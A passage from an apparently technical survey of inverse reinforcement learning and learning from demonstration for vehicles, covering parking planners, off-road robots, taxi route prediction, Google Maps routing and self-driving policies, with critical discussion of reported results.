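Four values describe the car: two for position, one for heading, and one for whether it is driving forward or in reverse. The planner divides the range of these values into a finite grid and searches it with A*, a standard search algorithm. A* repeatedly extends the partial path with the lowest estimated total cost, which is the cost so far plus an optimistic estimate of the remaining cost.

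According to van Laarhoven, the terms for lane distance, heading and bends depend on fine local details that the grid cannot represent. The search therefore ignores them and returns a rough path. A second stage then uses a numerical method called conjugate gradient to shift the points of that path gradually and reduce the full cost.

Smoothing can round off a corner but can't move the path to the other side of a row of parked cars. If the search picks the wrong aisle, the final path stays there even when a path through another aisle would have a lower full cost. The convergence argument for the 2004 algorithm therefore does not strictly apply to this planner.

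### Updating the weights

The program adds up each of the seven costs over all the driver's training paths to get a list of totals, µE. It then plans its own paths between the same starting points and goals and adds up their costs in the same way. As in the 2004 algorithm, it sets the next weights from the difference between µE and the closest blend of the planned totals so far. Finding that blend is a convex optimisation problem, so any local minimum is also a global one. If the planner reverses more than the driver did, the program raises the weight on reversing and plans all the paths again.

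Abbeel and colleagues added the prior knowledge that reversing must be penalised at least as much per metre as driving forward. (Syed and Schapire's variation of the 2004 algorithm also restricts the weights in advance.) Suppose these are the only two penalties, and in the first round the planner drives 40 metres more forward and 10 metres less in reverse than the driver does. The plain update would set the forward and reverse weights in the proportion 40 to −10, which would reward the car for reversing. The closest weights that satisfy the constraint are 15 and 15, which penalise both directions equally. Even if the driver reverses a lot, the learned weights can therefore make reversing as good as driving forward, but not better.

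### Fifteen runs with Junior

A person drove Junior, Stanford University's robotic car, while its sensors recorded the path. The researchers compared planned paths with the recorded ones, but the car did not drive itself in these experiments, so the study contains no evidence about how well a controller would follow the planned paths or what passengers would think of them.

The driver demonstrated each of three styles five times. "Nice" meant keeping to the lanes as far as possible, "sloppy" allowed leaving them, and "backward" allowed driving in reverse. For each style, the program learned from four demonstrations and planned a path for the fifth. The researchers repeated this with each demonstration held out in turn, for 15 runs in all.

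According to van Laarhoven, the program found weights for all three styles that produced paths very similar to the driver's. In his example of the sloppy style, the planned path differs slightly from the driver's but should have about the same cost.

The learning procedure allows such differences because it compares totals over all four training paths. Too much reversing on one path can therefore cancel too little on another. The 15 runs are also not independent tests, because each style has only five recordings and each recording is used in five runs.

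Van Laarhoven objects that nobody has a good way to measure the quality of these paths. The driver's path is only one acceptable answer, since there may be two equally good ways around an obstacle. He also notes that the problem is small, with seven costs and five examples per style, and expects that adding many variants of each cost, such as squared distances, would cause overfitting. The study makes a reasonable case that a few drives can replace some hand-tuning of a planner's weights, but its evidence that the resulting paths match a person's is weaker.

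### Maximum margin planning

Matching totals is an indirect way to reproduce a path. Two years before the parking study, *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) proposed learning a planner's costs by comparing whole paths. Each example was an outdoor map on which an expert had drawn a path from a start to a goal. The map was divided into cells, each with features such as slope, colour or vegetation.

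If the expert's path is the best one, its cost should be no higher than that of any other path between the same endpoints. Weights of zero satisfy this requirement trivially, because every path then has zero cost. Ratliff and colleagues therefore require the expert's path to have a lower cost by a margin that grows with the difference between the paths. The simplest measure of this difference, L(P), is the number of cells on path P that the expert did not visit.

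There are far too many possible paths to check one by one, but a planner can find the one that comes closest to breaking the rule. The learning problem is then to choose the weights w that minimise

λ‖w‖² + w·F(E) − min over P of [w·F(P) − L(P)],

where F(P) is the list of feature totals along path P, E is the expert's path, and λ sets how strongly the program prefers small weights. The program repeats four steps:

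1. Make every cell that the expert did not visit artificially cheaper by one unit.
2. Find the cheapest path on this altered map.
3. Raise the weight of each feature that the planned path has more of than the expert's, and lower the weight of each feature that it has less of.
4. Adjust any weights that break the engineers' rules, such as the rule that costs must be positive.

Suppose the expert takes ten cells of road instead of a shortcut across six cells of grass. Both weights start at 1, so the road has a cost of 10 and the shortcut a cost of 6. Each update changes the weights by 0.02 times the difference in feature totals, ignoring the λ term, so the road weight falls by 0.2 and the grass weight rises by 0.12. After two updates the costs are 6 for the road and 7.44 for the shortcut, and an ordinary planner would already take the road. Training continues because the required margin is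 6. After four updates the costs are 2 and 8.88, and the planner chooses the expert's path even on the altered map. The margin makes the planner somewhat less likely to err on slightly different terrain.

In step 4, engineers can add constraints based on their own knowledge, for example that one kind of terrain must be penalized at least twice as heavily as another. The parking study's rule about reversing is the same type of constraint.

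Ratliff and colleagues trained the program twice on satellite images, each time with a single example path. After training on a path that followed a road, the planner stayed on the road in a separate part of the map. After training on a path that kept to the trees, it stayed in the trees. They also tested two alternatives to maximum margin planning on maps made with a laser scanner on a helicopter. The first, a classifier that copied the expert's next move, was right 70 to 85 percent of the time but produced poor paths, as the theory of compounding errors would predict. For the second, a person labelled areas as low, medium or high cost, and they fitted a regression to the labels. The resulting cost map looked right, but the paths planned on it were much worse than those from maximum margin planning.

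In return, the method loses the 2004 algorithm's guarantee for every permitted reward. Ratliff and colleagues consider that guarantee a strong demand and aim only to reproduce the expert's choices, without assuming that the expert has a reward. The method is designed to learn from several maps at once and apply the result to new ones. It also produces a single set of weights, whereas the 2004 algorithm produces a collection of policies that the user must choose from or mix.

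### Crusher

The most extensive field test of learned planning costs from this period used Crusher, a large off-road vehicle that can cross ditches, boulders and dense vegetation. In *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010) report that engineers at Carnegie Mellon University first wrote Crusher's cost functions by hand. Over more than three years, the engineers made 145 changes to the structure of the function that turned onboard sensor data into costs, and more than 300 changes to its parameters. Silver and colleagues estimate that this took hundreds of hours.

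The learned version used LEARCH, an extension of maximum margin planning to costs that are not weighted sums. LEARCH counts how often the planned path and the expert's path cross each kind of terrain. It then fits a simple function that is positive where the planner goes too often and negative where it goes too rarely, and multiplies the current cost by the exponential of that function, which keeps every cost above zero.

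The method had trouble with imperfect human driving. If an expert goes left around a large obstacle when going right would have been slightly shorter, no positive cost for uniform ground can make the longer route the cheapest. The basic algorithm then pushes the cost of that ground towards zero, which spoils what it has learned from other examples. To counter this, Silver and colleagues gave equal total weight to terrain visited too often and terrain visited too seldom. They also let the program replace each expert path with the cheapest path in a narrow corridor around it, since nobody drives a perfect line. In one experiment, a filter removed about a tenth of the moments in a drive because they were inconsistent with the rest. A typical case is a driver who heads into a dead end before seeing it.

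Silver and colleagues first tested costs learned from satellite and aerial data. On a site of two square kilometres, drawing example paths took 12 minutes, while labelling terrain and tuning its costs by hand took an hour. The learned map also matched new expert paths better, with an average mismatch of 0.43 against 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. In two field trials, Crusher drove the same course with each kind of map:

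| Trial and map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Highest cost at any point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| 1, hand-tuned | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| 2, learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| 2, hand-tuned | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |

Crusher took slightly longer routes with the learned maps, but the total cost was 23 percent lower in one trial and 15 percent lower in the other. The costs in the table come from the vehicle's onboard sensors and the older hand-written cost function, so they don't obviously favour the learned maps. Two courses are a small sample, though Crusher also drove more than 600 kilometres with learned maps in tests that its sponsor monitored.

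The team then learned the onboard cost function from about three kilometres of driving by remote control, which took a few hours of human time. Crusher has a global planner, which finds a route to the goal without regard to how the vehicle can turn, and a local planner, which chooses from the short movements the vehicle can make. Silver and colleagues trained one cost function with the global planner and two with the local planner. For one of the local versions, they first replaced the expert's path with the nearest movement available to the local planner. Crusher then drove 295 stretches between waypoints with each cost function, about 39 kilometres in total.

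| Cost function | Average commanded speed (m/s) | Direction changes per metre | Safety stops per stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | 3.24 | 0.107 | 0.027 |
| Learned with the global planner | 3.34 | 0.081 | 0.054 |
| Learned with the local planner | 3.28 | 0.100 | 0.034 |
| Learned with the local planner, adjusted paths | 3.39 | 0.082 | 0.030 |

The last version was faster than the hand-tuned function and changed direction less often, both by statistically significant margins. The difference in safety stops was not significant, and Silver and colleagues describe the level of safety as seemingly equal. The averages correspond to about nine stops against eight, so few that the trial could have missed a moderate increase in risk.

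The version learned with the global planner had about 16 emergency stops, a significant increase. Its learned costs were high enough to keep an unconstrained planner away from obstacles, but the vehicle used them with the local planner, which can only make wide turns and needs higher costs to start one. This limits the claim that a reward is the most transferable description of a task, because Crusher's learned costs worked well only with the kind of planner used to learn them.

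### Parking systems in 2025 and 2026

Recent research on automated parking uses many demonstrations, but mostly to train neural networks directly. The network in *E2E Parking Dataset* (2025) learns by behavioural cloning. It receives images from four cameras, the position of the parking space and the car's motion, and copies the expert's throttle, brake, steering and gear. The expert is often a program, as in *ParkingScenes* (2026), a dataset for simulated parking that uses automatically generated trajectories.

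*Learning Reliable Parking Policies via Offline Reinforcement Learning with Quantized Action Representations* (Yang, Peng and Ma, 2026) also takes its demonstrations from software. Hybrid A*, a version of A* for vehicles with limited steering, finds a rough path, and an optimiser refines it. The program then rotates the planned movements slightly to add variety. In simulation, a network that copied the demonstrations parked successfully in 88.2 percent of attempts and collided in 11.8 percent. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of demonstrations and a reward, raised success to 96.5 percent and cut collisions to 2.8 percent. Yang, Peng and Ma wrote the reward by hand, with terms for parking accuracy, collisions, path length and smoothness.

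Other systems use an expert to get reinforcement learning started. *REAP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to steer from camera images, using a simulator built from scans of real garages. The network could learn by copying a simple geometric planner whenever the planner could find a path from the car's current position. Like the expert in DAgger, the planner therefore gave guidance in states that the learner had reached. The share of copying fell to zero over 8,000 rounds of training, as learning from a hand-designed reward replaced it.

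In 200 simulated attempts to park in ordinary spaces, the REAP network succeeded 83.5 percent of the time and collided 11.5 percent of the time. Hybrid A*, which had a map of the garage, succeeded 67.5 percent of the time and never collided; otherwise it found no path in time. In very narrow mechanical spaces, with about 10 centimetres of clearance on each side, the network collided 28.5 percent of the time. Li and colleagues write that their measures do not formally guarantee safety.

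*ParkingWorld* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) started from the REAP network and added human corrections. When the simulated car fails, the program returns it to an earlier position and a person shows how to recover. Training pairs moments from the failed attempt with moments from the correction. In 20 attempts per method on a real car, this system parked 16 times and came too close to an obstacle once. Hybrid A* parked 7 times with no near-collisions, and an earlier network trained by imitation parked 6 times with 9 near-collisions.

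In ParkingWorld, human corrections change the policy but not the reward, which the researchers set by hand. A successful parking manoeuvre earns 50 points, a collision loses 50 and running out of time loses 3. Ignoring discounting and the smaller penalties at each step, a manoeuvre that ends in either success or a collision scores better on average than running out of time if its chance of success is above 47 percent. The 2008 planner ruled out such risks by giving collisions a very large weight.

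Researchers still fit planner weights to human driving in related problems. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) fits them for small vehicles that travel next to each other. Its planner generates a limited set of possible movements at each moment, and the program finds the weights that best predict which one the driver chose. It assumes that the probability of a movement falls exponentially as its total weighted penalty rises. As in the parking study, the researchers restrict the weights in advance, here by ruling out negative ones.

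## Route choice and driving on public roads

In the parking study, one driver repeated each style five times, so a single set of costs could fit all five recordings. Drivers on public roads prefer different routes, and many change their route with the weather or the hour. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) cite earlier research in which 102 drivers took 2,517 routes, only 35 percent of which were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. Ziebart and colleagues also asked 21 college students to choose among seven routes for a familiar trip under six conditions, such as rush hour or fresh snow. At most eight students preferred the same route under any one condition, and 15 changed their choice with the conditions. Four commercial map services recommended three different routes for the same trip.

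No single cost function gives all of these routes the lowest cost. Ziebart and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, therefore fitted costs that give every route a probability. Researchers later used their method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, to choose routes for Google Maps and to control a car on the Las Vegas Strip.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

For 12 weeks, GPS devices logged the movements of 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh. The recordings cover more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. Ziebart and colleagues chose taxi drivers for their knowledge of alternative routes through a city. Half of these drivers had at least nine years of experience.

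GPS readings are noisy and arrive several seconds apart. The researchers fitted them to a road map with a particle filter, which simulates many possible vehicles and favours those that best match the readings. They then cut the traces into about 13,000 trips wherever a cab stood still for long enough. This step is error-prone because a stop to let out a passenger can look like a wait at a long red light. They discarded about 30 percent of the trips as too short, circular or noisy.

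In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues model the road network as a Markov decision process, with more than 300,000 road segments as states and more than 900,000 transitions between them as actions. Each path has 22 features, which record the miles driven by road type, speed class and number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind, from straight ahead to hard left. Each destination gives a slightly different decision process because the trip ends there, but the feature weights are the same in all of them, so trips to one destination help to predict trips to another.

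### Path probabilities from feature totals

Like the 2004 algorithm, the method matches the expert's feature totals, but very different patterns of driving can produce the same totals. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both numbers by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip but one, then driving in circles on the interstate and crossing 12 bridges on that trip.

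Ziebart and colleagues choose the matching distribution with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread over the paths. This distribution favours one path over another only as much as the feature totals require.

Let f(p) be the list of feature totals along path p, and f_E the experts' average. The problem is to maximise

−Σ P(p) log P(p), subject to Σ P(p) f(p) = f_E and Σ P(p) = 1,

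where each sum runs over all paths. The standard approach is to attach a multiplier to each constraint, here a list w for the features and a number c for the total probability, and set the derivative with respect to each P(p) to zero:

−log P(p) − 1 + w·f(p) + c = 0.

Solving for P(p) gives

P(p) = exp(w·f(p)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(w·f(q)) over all paths q.

The multipliers w act as reward weights, and w·f(p) is the reward of path p. Paths with equal rewards have equal probabilities, and one extra unit of reward makes a path e (about 2.7) times as probable.

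The program still has to find w. It looks for the weights that make the recorded trips most probable. The average log-probability of a trip is

L(w) = w·f_E − log Z.

The derivative of log Z is Σ P(p) f(p), the feature totals that the model expects, so the gradient is

∇L = f_E − Σ P(p) f(p).

The gradient of L is the experts' totals minus the model's. If the model predicts more hard left turns than the drivers made, the program lowers their weight. Every local maximum of L is also a global maximum, so small steps along the gradient lead to the best weights. With those weights the totals match, so the model, like the 2004 algorithm, scores as well as the drivers on average under any weighted sum of the same features.

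All of this is exact when each action has only one possible outcome, as a turn on a road map does. When outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues give an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

### Two routes in numbers

Suppose cab drivers can reach the airport by interstate in 12 minutes with no hard turns, or by back streets in 10 minutes with four hard turns. In 100 recorded trips, they took the interstate 70 times. Let each minute have a fixed cost of 1, so that the only unknown is h, the cost of a hard turn. The interstate costs 12 and the back streets cost 10 + 4h. The probability of taking the interstate is therefore

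P = e^(−12) / (e^(−12) + e^(−10 − 4h)) = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − 4h)).

If h starts at 0, P is only 0.12, and the predicted average is 0.88 × 4 = 3.52 hard turns per trip. The drivers averaged 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. The gradient is 1.2 − 3.52 = −2.32, so the reward for turning must fall, which means h must rise. With a step size of 0.1, h rises to 0.23 and P to 0.26. The predicted average is now 2.98 turns, and the next step raises h to 0.41. The steps shrink as h approaches 0.71, where P is 0.70 and the predicted average matches the drivers' 1.2 turns per trip. At that value of h, a hard turn counts as much as 43 seconds of driving.

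An ordinary planner with these costs would take the interstate every time, because 12 is less than 12.85. With h below 0.5, it would take the back streets every time. No value of h makes the planner split its trips 70 to 30. Maximum margin planning has even more trouble, because it requires each demonstrated route to beat every alternative by a margin, and the drivers demonstrated both routes. Ziebart and colleagues point out that this conflict is common when drivers are imperfect or when the features omit something that matters to the drivers. A probabilistic model treats the 30 trips through the back streets as less likely choices, and they keep h from rising further.

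A city has too many paths to list, so the program computes Z by working backwards from the destination, which it gives a value of 1. For any other road segment, it multiplies the value of each segment that can follow by e^(−cost) and adds up the results. The sum is the segment's value, and each term's share of the sum is the probability of that turn. A second pass starts at the origin and uses these probabilities to calculate the expected number of times a driver uses each road. To save time in the taxi experiment, Ziebart and colleagues considered only a smaller set of reasonably good paths.

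Some earlier methods also used probabilities, but assigned them separately at each junction, based on how good the best route after each turn was. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the same place, and two of them share their first street. A junction-by-junction model splits the probability equally between the two first turns, so the separate route gets 50 percent and the other two get 25 percent each. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third.

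### How well the model predicted cab routes

Ziebart and colleagues trained on 20 percent of the trips and tested on the other 7,403. Each method predicted a trip's route from its start and destination.

| Method | Average distance shared with the real route | Routes at least 90% the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by road speed | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Junction-by-junction costs | 77.7% | 50.8% |
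| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum entropy model beat the junction-by-junction method by only one or two points, though the difference was statistically significant. The gap is clearer in the probabilities the two models assigned to drivers' actual routes. Based on the average log-probability, the maximum entropy model's were nearly three times as high. The fastest-route method is a weak baseline because it estimated speed from the class of road and ignored traffic.

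*Navigate Like a Cabbie* added features for the time of day, the day of the week, and current accidents, congestion and closures. It also gave each road segment its own adjustable cost, to cover anything the other features missed. The predicted route now shared 82.6 percent of its distance with the real one, and 61 percent of routes matched by at least 90 percent. The added features may not account for all of the improvement, because this model was trained on 80 percent of the trips instead of 20 percent.

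The same probabilities can be used to predict a driver's next turn and destination. At 55,725 junctions with a real choice, the model predicted the next turn correctly 93.2 percent of the time when given the destination, and 91 percent without the traffic and time features. The best method that counted past turns reached 86.2 percent. The model can infer an unknown destination using Bayes' rule, because a cab heading west is taking a very inefficient, and so improbable, route to anywhere in the east. After a tenth of the trip, its average error was 6.7 kilometres, compared with 7.7 for an earlier system called Predestination. After a fifth of the trip, the errors were 5.8 and 7.3 kilometres, and the two systems had similar errors from two-fifths of the trip onwards.

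These tests measure how well the model predicts cab drivers. Ziebart and colleagues had also hoped to recommend routes, but they consider the quality of a recommendation hard to assess and did not test it.

### Google Maps

Fifteen years later, Google researchers applied the same idea to the world's roads. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) used a road graph with 200 million states and 110 million training routes. The routes came from two weeks of trips by people using the app's navigation.

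Learning a reward suits this task because each request can have a new destination, and the reward of a road segment stays the same wherever the trip ends. A table of which turn to take would need a separate entry for each combination of road and destination, making it 200 million times as large as a table of rewards. As Barnes (2023) explains in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, Google can compute and store the reward of every segment in advance. When someone asks for a route, an ordinary search finds the path with the highest total reward, and no neural network has to run while the user waits.

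Training began from the engineers' existing cost function, which combined predicted travel time with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Barnes and colleagues then tried several kinds of reward. The simplest was a weighted sum of features with about 3,900 parameters worldwide. The most successful added a small neural network's output to a separate correction for each road segment, with 360 million parameters in all. The team divided the world into regions and trained each region's reward separately.

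#### Limiting the sum over paths

The sum Z can be infinite on a road network because drivers can go round in circles forever. Suppose every junction offers two ways to continue and every road has a cost of c. There are 2ⁿ paths of n roads, each with a weight of e^(−cn), so they add (2e^(−c))ⁿ to Z. If c is above log 2, or about 0.69, this shrinks as n grows and the sum is finite. If c is lower, the number of paths grows faster than their weights shrink, and the sum is infinite. Barnes and colleagues prove a general version of this condition. During training, they saw the error jump when costs came close to zero, and managed the problem by choosing starting values carefully and taking small steps.

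Their algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, avoids the infinite sum. Starting from points along the recorded route, it assigns probabilities to alternatives over the next H road segments. Beyond that, it follows only the best path to the destination. With H = 0 it becomes a form of maximum margin planning, and with an unlimited H, the maximum entropy method. A horizon of 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70 percent faster than the maximum entropy method.

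#### The gain in route quality

Barnes and colleagues counted a predicted route as correct only if it matched the traveller's route exactly. They compared the methods in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila and Orlando, and then trained the best one for driving worldwide.

| Method | Driving, nine areas | Two-wheelers, nine areas | Driving, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% | 38.9% |
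| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.8% |
| Learned reward, weighted sum | 45.5% | 49.4% | not tested |
| Learned reward, network plus corrections | 50.3% | 55.6% | 49.6% |

The published gains of 15.9 percent for driving and 24.1 percent for two-wheelers are relative to the hand-tuned version. The share of exact matches for driving worldwide rose by just under seven percentage points. Barnes describes both gains as global, but the study had no worldwide data for two-wheelers.

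Most of the improvement came from the richer reward. With the same network and corrections, the maximum entropy method matched 50.1 percent of drives in the nine areas, 0.2 points behind the new algorithm. The new algorithm's lead over its closest rivals has p-values of 0.051 for driving and 0.122 for two-wheelers, both above the usual threshold of 0.05, though Barnes and colleagues call the lead significant.

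Many of the largest corrections fixed errors in the map. In Nottingham, the data marked a road as private because it had a gate, so Google Maps sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. But the gate was almost never closed and people drove through it regularly, so the program raised the reward for that segment. In Spokane, the map showed a road as open although flexible posts blocked it, and the program learned a large penalty for that road.

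These corrections are useful, but they are far from the short, transferable description of a task that Ng and Russell had in mind. What the program learns about the Nottingham gate applies to no other road. Even the regional rewards did worse when the researchers tested them outside their own regions, possibly because local preferences differ.

The exact-match score is also an imperfect measure of what people want, because all the recorded travellers were using navigation and some were presumably following a suggested route rather than choosing one. Barnes reports improvements in live experiments with Google Maps users but gives no figures.

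The Google study appeared at a machine learning conference in 2024, and transport researchers have continued this line of work. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of the field, lists, among others, a study on rewards that depend on context and one on planning routes around a driver's preferences.

### Learning how to drive the car

A route planner chooses among a finite number of turns, but a car can accelerate and steer in infinitely many ways, so a program cannot add up every possible path. In *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration*, Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard (2015) replaced the average over all paths with the features of the best one. They wanted passengers to be able to show a car the style they find comfortable by driving it themselves. The program uses that driving to fit the weights of a cost function, whose terms include acceleration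 and distance to other cars. A planner uses the cost function to compute new trajectories. They report that the program reproduced different styles from real drivers' data.

Researchers also use learned rewards to predict what other drivers will do. According to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a weighted sum of features can capture an individual's driving style, and some systems learn a separate reward for each kind of situation.

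#### A planner for the Las Vegas Strip

Another way to avoid the infinite sum is to consider only a short list of possible movements. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues at Motional, a self-driving car company, did this in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They describe their system, DriveIRL, as the first learned planner to drive a car in dense city traffic using inverse reinforcement learning.

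DriveIRL plans in three stages, and only the last one learns from people:

1. A hand-written program generates 50 to 150 trajectories along the route, with accelerations from hard braking to moderate speeding up.
2. A hand-written safety filter removes the dangerous ones.
3. A neural network with about 88,700 parameters scores the rest, and the car follows the one with the highest score.

The filter checks what would happen if the car followed a trajectory for one second and then braked firmly, at 2.5 metres per second squared. It assumes that the vehicles around the car brake harder, at 3.5 metres per second squared. If the gap to the vehicle ahead would fall below 1.5 metres, the filter rejects the trajectory.

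For example, suppose both cars are travelling at 10 metres per second. The front car needs about 14 metres to stop. The DriveIRL car covers 10 metres in the first second and then needs 20 more to stop, so it must start at least 17 metres behind. A limit on how abruptly it can start braking makes the true distance slightly longer.

Phan-Minh and colleagues used about 556 hours of training data from a skilled driver in Las Vegas, cut into 182,032 scenarios of 11 seconds. They removed every scenario in which the driver changed lanes, because they mainly wanted the car to learn how to follow traffic. It therefore learned mostly how fast to go and how much room to leave.

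As in maximum entropy learning on a road map, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its score, but here the probabilities sum to one over only the generated trajectories. The network computes the score from six groups of features that the engineers chose, such as the time until a collision, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the most abrupt change in acceleration.

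Several of these engineering choices greatly affected the collision rate in simulation. The rate was 0.001 for the complete system and 0.055 without the time-to-collision feature. The generated trajectories usually did not include the recorded driver's, so the program trained on the closest match, much as Silver and colleagues had adjusted the expert's paths for Crusher. When the researchers did not remove unsafe trajectories before choosing this match, the collision rate was 0.036.

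In a larger test, the learned planner's collision rate was 0.001 with the safety filter and 0.003 without it. The Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following traffic, had a rate of 0.005. The learned planner also stayed much closer to the human driver's path than the formula did, but the formula gave a more comfortable ride. The other vehicles in the simulation replayed their recorded movements and could not react, so some collisions might not have happened on a real road.

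Phan-Minh and colleagues then tested the car on the Strip, with a trained operator ready to take over. Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles. The operator took over where the test rules required it, such as at construction zones and bus stops, and twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only where the rules required it.

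The car handled heavy traffic, sudden braking ahead and vehicles cutting in. But it drove fewer than 16 miles autonomously, which is too little to show how safe it is. There were two interventions without the filter and none with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Imitating recorded traffic with a classifier

DriveIRL's engineers had to choose the features on which its reward depends. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the reward depends instead on D, a classifier's estimate of the probability that a given state and action came from a human driver and not from the learner. The reward is −log(1 − D), which is about 0.1 if D is 0.1 and 2.3 if D is 0.9. As the learner's driving becomes more like a human's, the classifier is trained on the latest driving to detect the remaining differences. *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*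 (Kuefler, Morton and colleagues, 2017) applied GAIL to 45 minutes of recorded traffic on each of two Californian highways. In ten-second simulations, behavioural cloning was more accurate for about the first two seconds, but then its errors built up. GAIL was the only learning method in the comparison that kept the car on the road for long stretches, and its rate of lane changes was the closest to that of human drivers. However, on straight roads it alternated unnaturally between small left and right steering movements.

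### Near-accidents are rare in driving data

Good drivers avoid danger, so even a very large set of recordings contains few examples of how to escape it. Imitation also doesn't directly show a learner that scraping a parked car is worse than driving slightly too slowly.

The maximum entropy method does not remove this problem. If the recordings contain no collisions, the gradient for the collision weight is zero minus the expected number of collisions under the model. The weight therefore keeps falling, more and more slowly, without reaching a value that the data support. Its final size depends on when the engineers stop training or how strongly they penalise large weights. In both the parking planner and DriveIRL, engineers dealt with collisions by hand.

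Researchers at Waymo, which develops self-driving taxis, and their colleagues took a similar approach with a much larger dataset. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. They trained a policy to do two things at once, which were to copy the recorded drivers and to score well on a simple reward:

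expected total reward + λ × average log-probability of the human actions,

where λ sets the importance of imitation. The reward has only two terms. The car loses points when it comes within one metre of another vehicle, and when it comes within one metre of the edge of the road or leaves it. In both cases, it loses more as the distance gets worse. Nothing in the reward covers comfort, traffic rules or progress towards the destination, because Lu and colleagues expected the policy to learn these from the recordings.

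The policy has plenty of human examples to copy in common situations, but it learns mostly from the reward in unusual ones, where examples are scarce. It trains in a simulator, so it can learn from the results of its own mistakes.

To find difficult segments, the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether one of Waymo's own planners would have a collision or near miss if it drove the segment in simulation. The hardest segments were difficult for that planner, but not necessarily dangerous for a human driver. All the methods below were trained on the hardest 10 percent of segments. A failure is a collision or leaving the road.

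| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Hand-written reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combined method had 38 percent fewer failures than the better of the two imitation methods. Over all segments, it did no better than adversarial imitation, and the car covered about a tenth less distance than the human driver. Part of the gain in safety may come from slower driving, which gives the car fewer chances to hit something. In another experiment, adding a small reward for progress increased the distance considerably without a large increase in failures.

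The policy trained on the reward alone swerved more and accelerated abruptly. In one example, it slowed down in the middle of a junction and another car hit it from behind. The human recordings help to prevent this kind of behaviour.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether imitation would improve with a higher proportion of difficult examples. Behavioural cloning failed on 7.7 percent of the hardest test segments when trained on only the hardest 1 percent of segments, compared with 5.8 percent when trained on the hardest 10 percent, because the smaller set gave it too little data. The combined method also got worse with the smaller set, but failed on 3.6 percent.

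In a sample of 80 scenarios, the combined method clipped objects 8 times and left the road twice, while adversarial imitation clipped objects 16 times and left the road 8 times. However, the combined method had 7 collisions after entering the wrong lane or merging badly, and adversarial imitation had none. Other vehicles also hit the combined method's car 15 times, compared with 6 for adversarial imitation. The other vehicles only replayed their recorded movements, so they could not brake when the learned car behaved differently from the original driver.

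More recently, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy in a simulator full of other learning cars, using a reward that the engineers wrote. The simulated cars drove 1.6 billion kilometres and could get into dangerous situations and crash without hurting anyone. The policy achieved the best results at the time on three driving benchmarks, although it had never trained on human driving. Like the Waymo policy, it drove only in simulation.

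## The first aerobatic helicopters and their unsafe reward weights

A program can practise driving in a simulator because engineers know roughly how a car responds to its controls, but helicopters are harder to simulate. As Abbeel, Ganapathi and Ng point out in *Learning vehicular dynamics, with application to modeling helicopters*, no textbook model accurately predicts a helicopter's motion from its dimensions and specifications, so engineers must learn at least part of the dynamics model from flight data. Nobody had a good reward function for aerobatics either.

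A team at Stanford University tried to learn both the dynamics model and the reward weights from a human pilot. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006) reports that the team's model helicopter completed four manoeuvres that no autonomous helicopter had flown before. The team fitted the dynamics model to flight data but set the reward weights largely by hand, because the weights from the 2004 algorithm were often too dangerous to fly.

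### Why a helicopter is hard to control

Ng, Kim and colleagues explain in *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning* why even the simplest task, hovering in place, is difficult. If the main rotor turns clockwise, the body tends to spin anticlockwise. The tail rotor blows air sideways to stop the spin, but this also pushes the whole helicopter to the left. To stay in place, the helicopter has to tilt slightly to the right.

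The pilot has four controls. One tilts the helicopter forwards or backwards, another tilts it left or right, and a third turns the nose by changing the thrust of the tail rotor. The fourth, the *collective*, changes the angle of all the main rotor blades together, which changes the main thrust. When the angle is negative, the rotor blows air towards the top of the helicopter, which lets it fly upside down.

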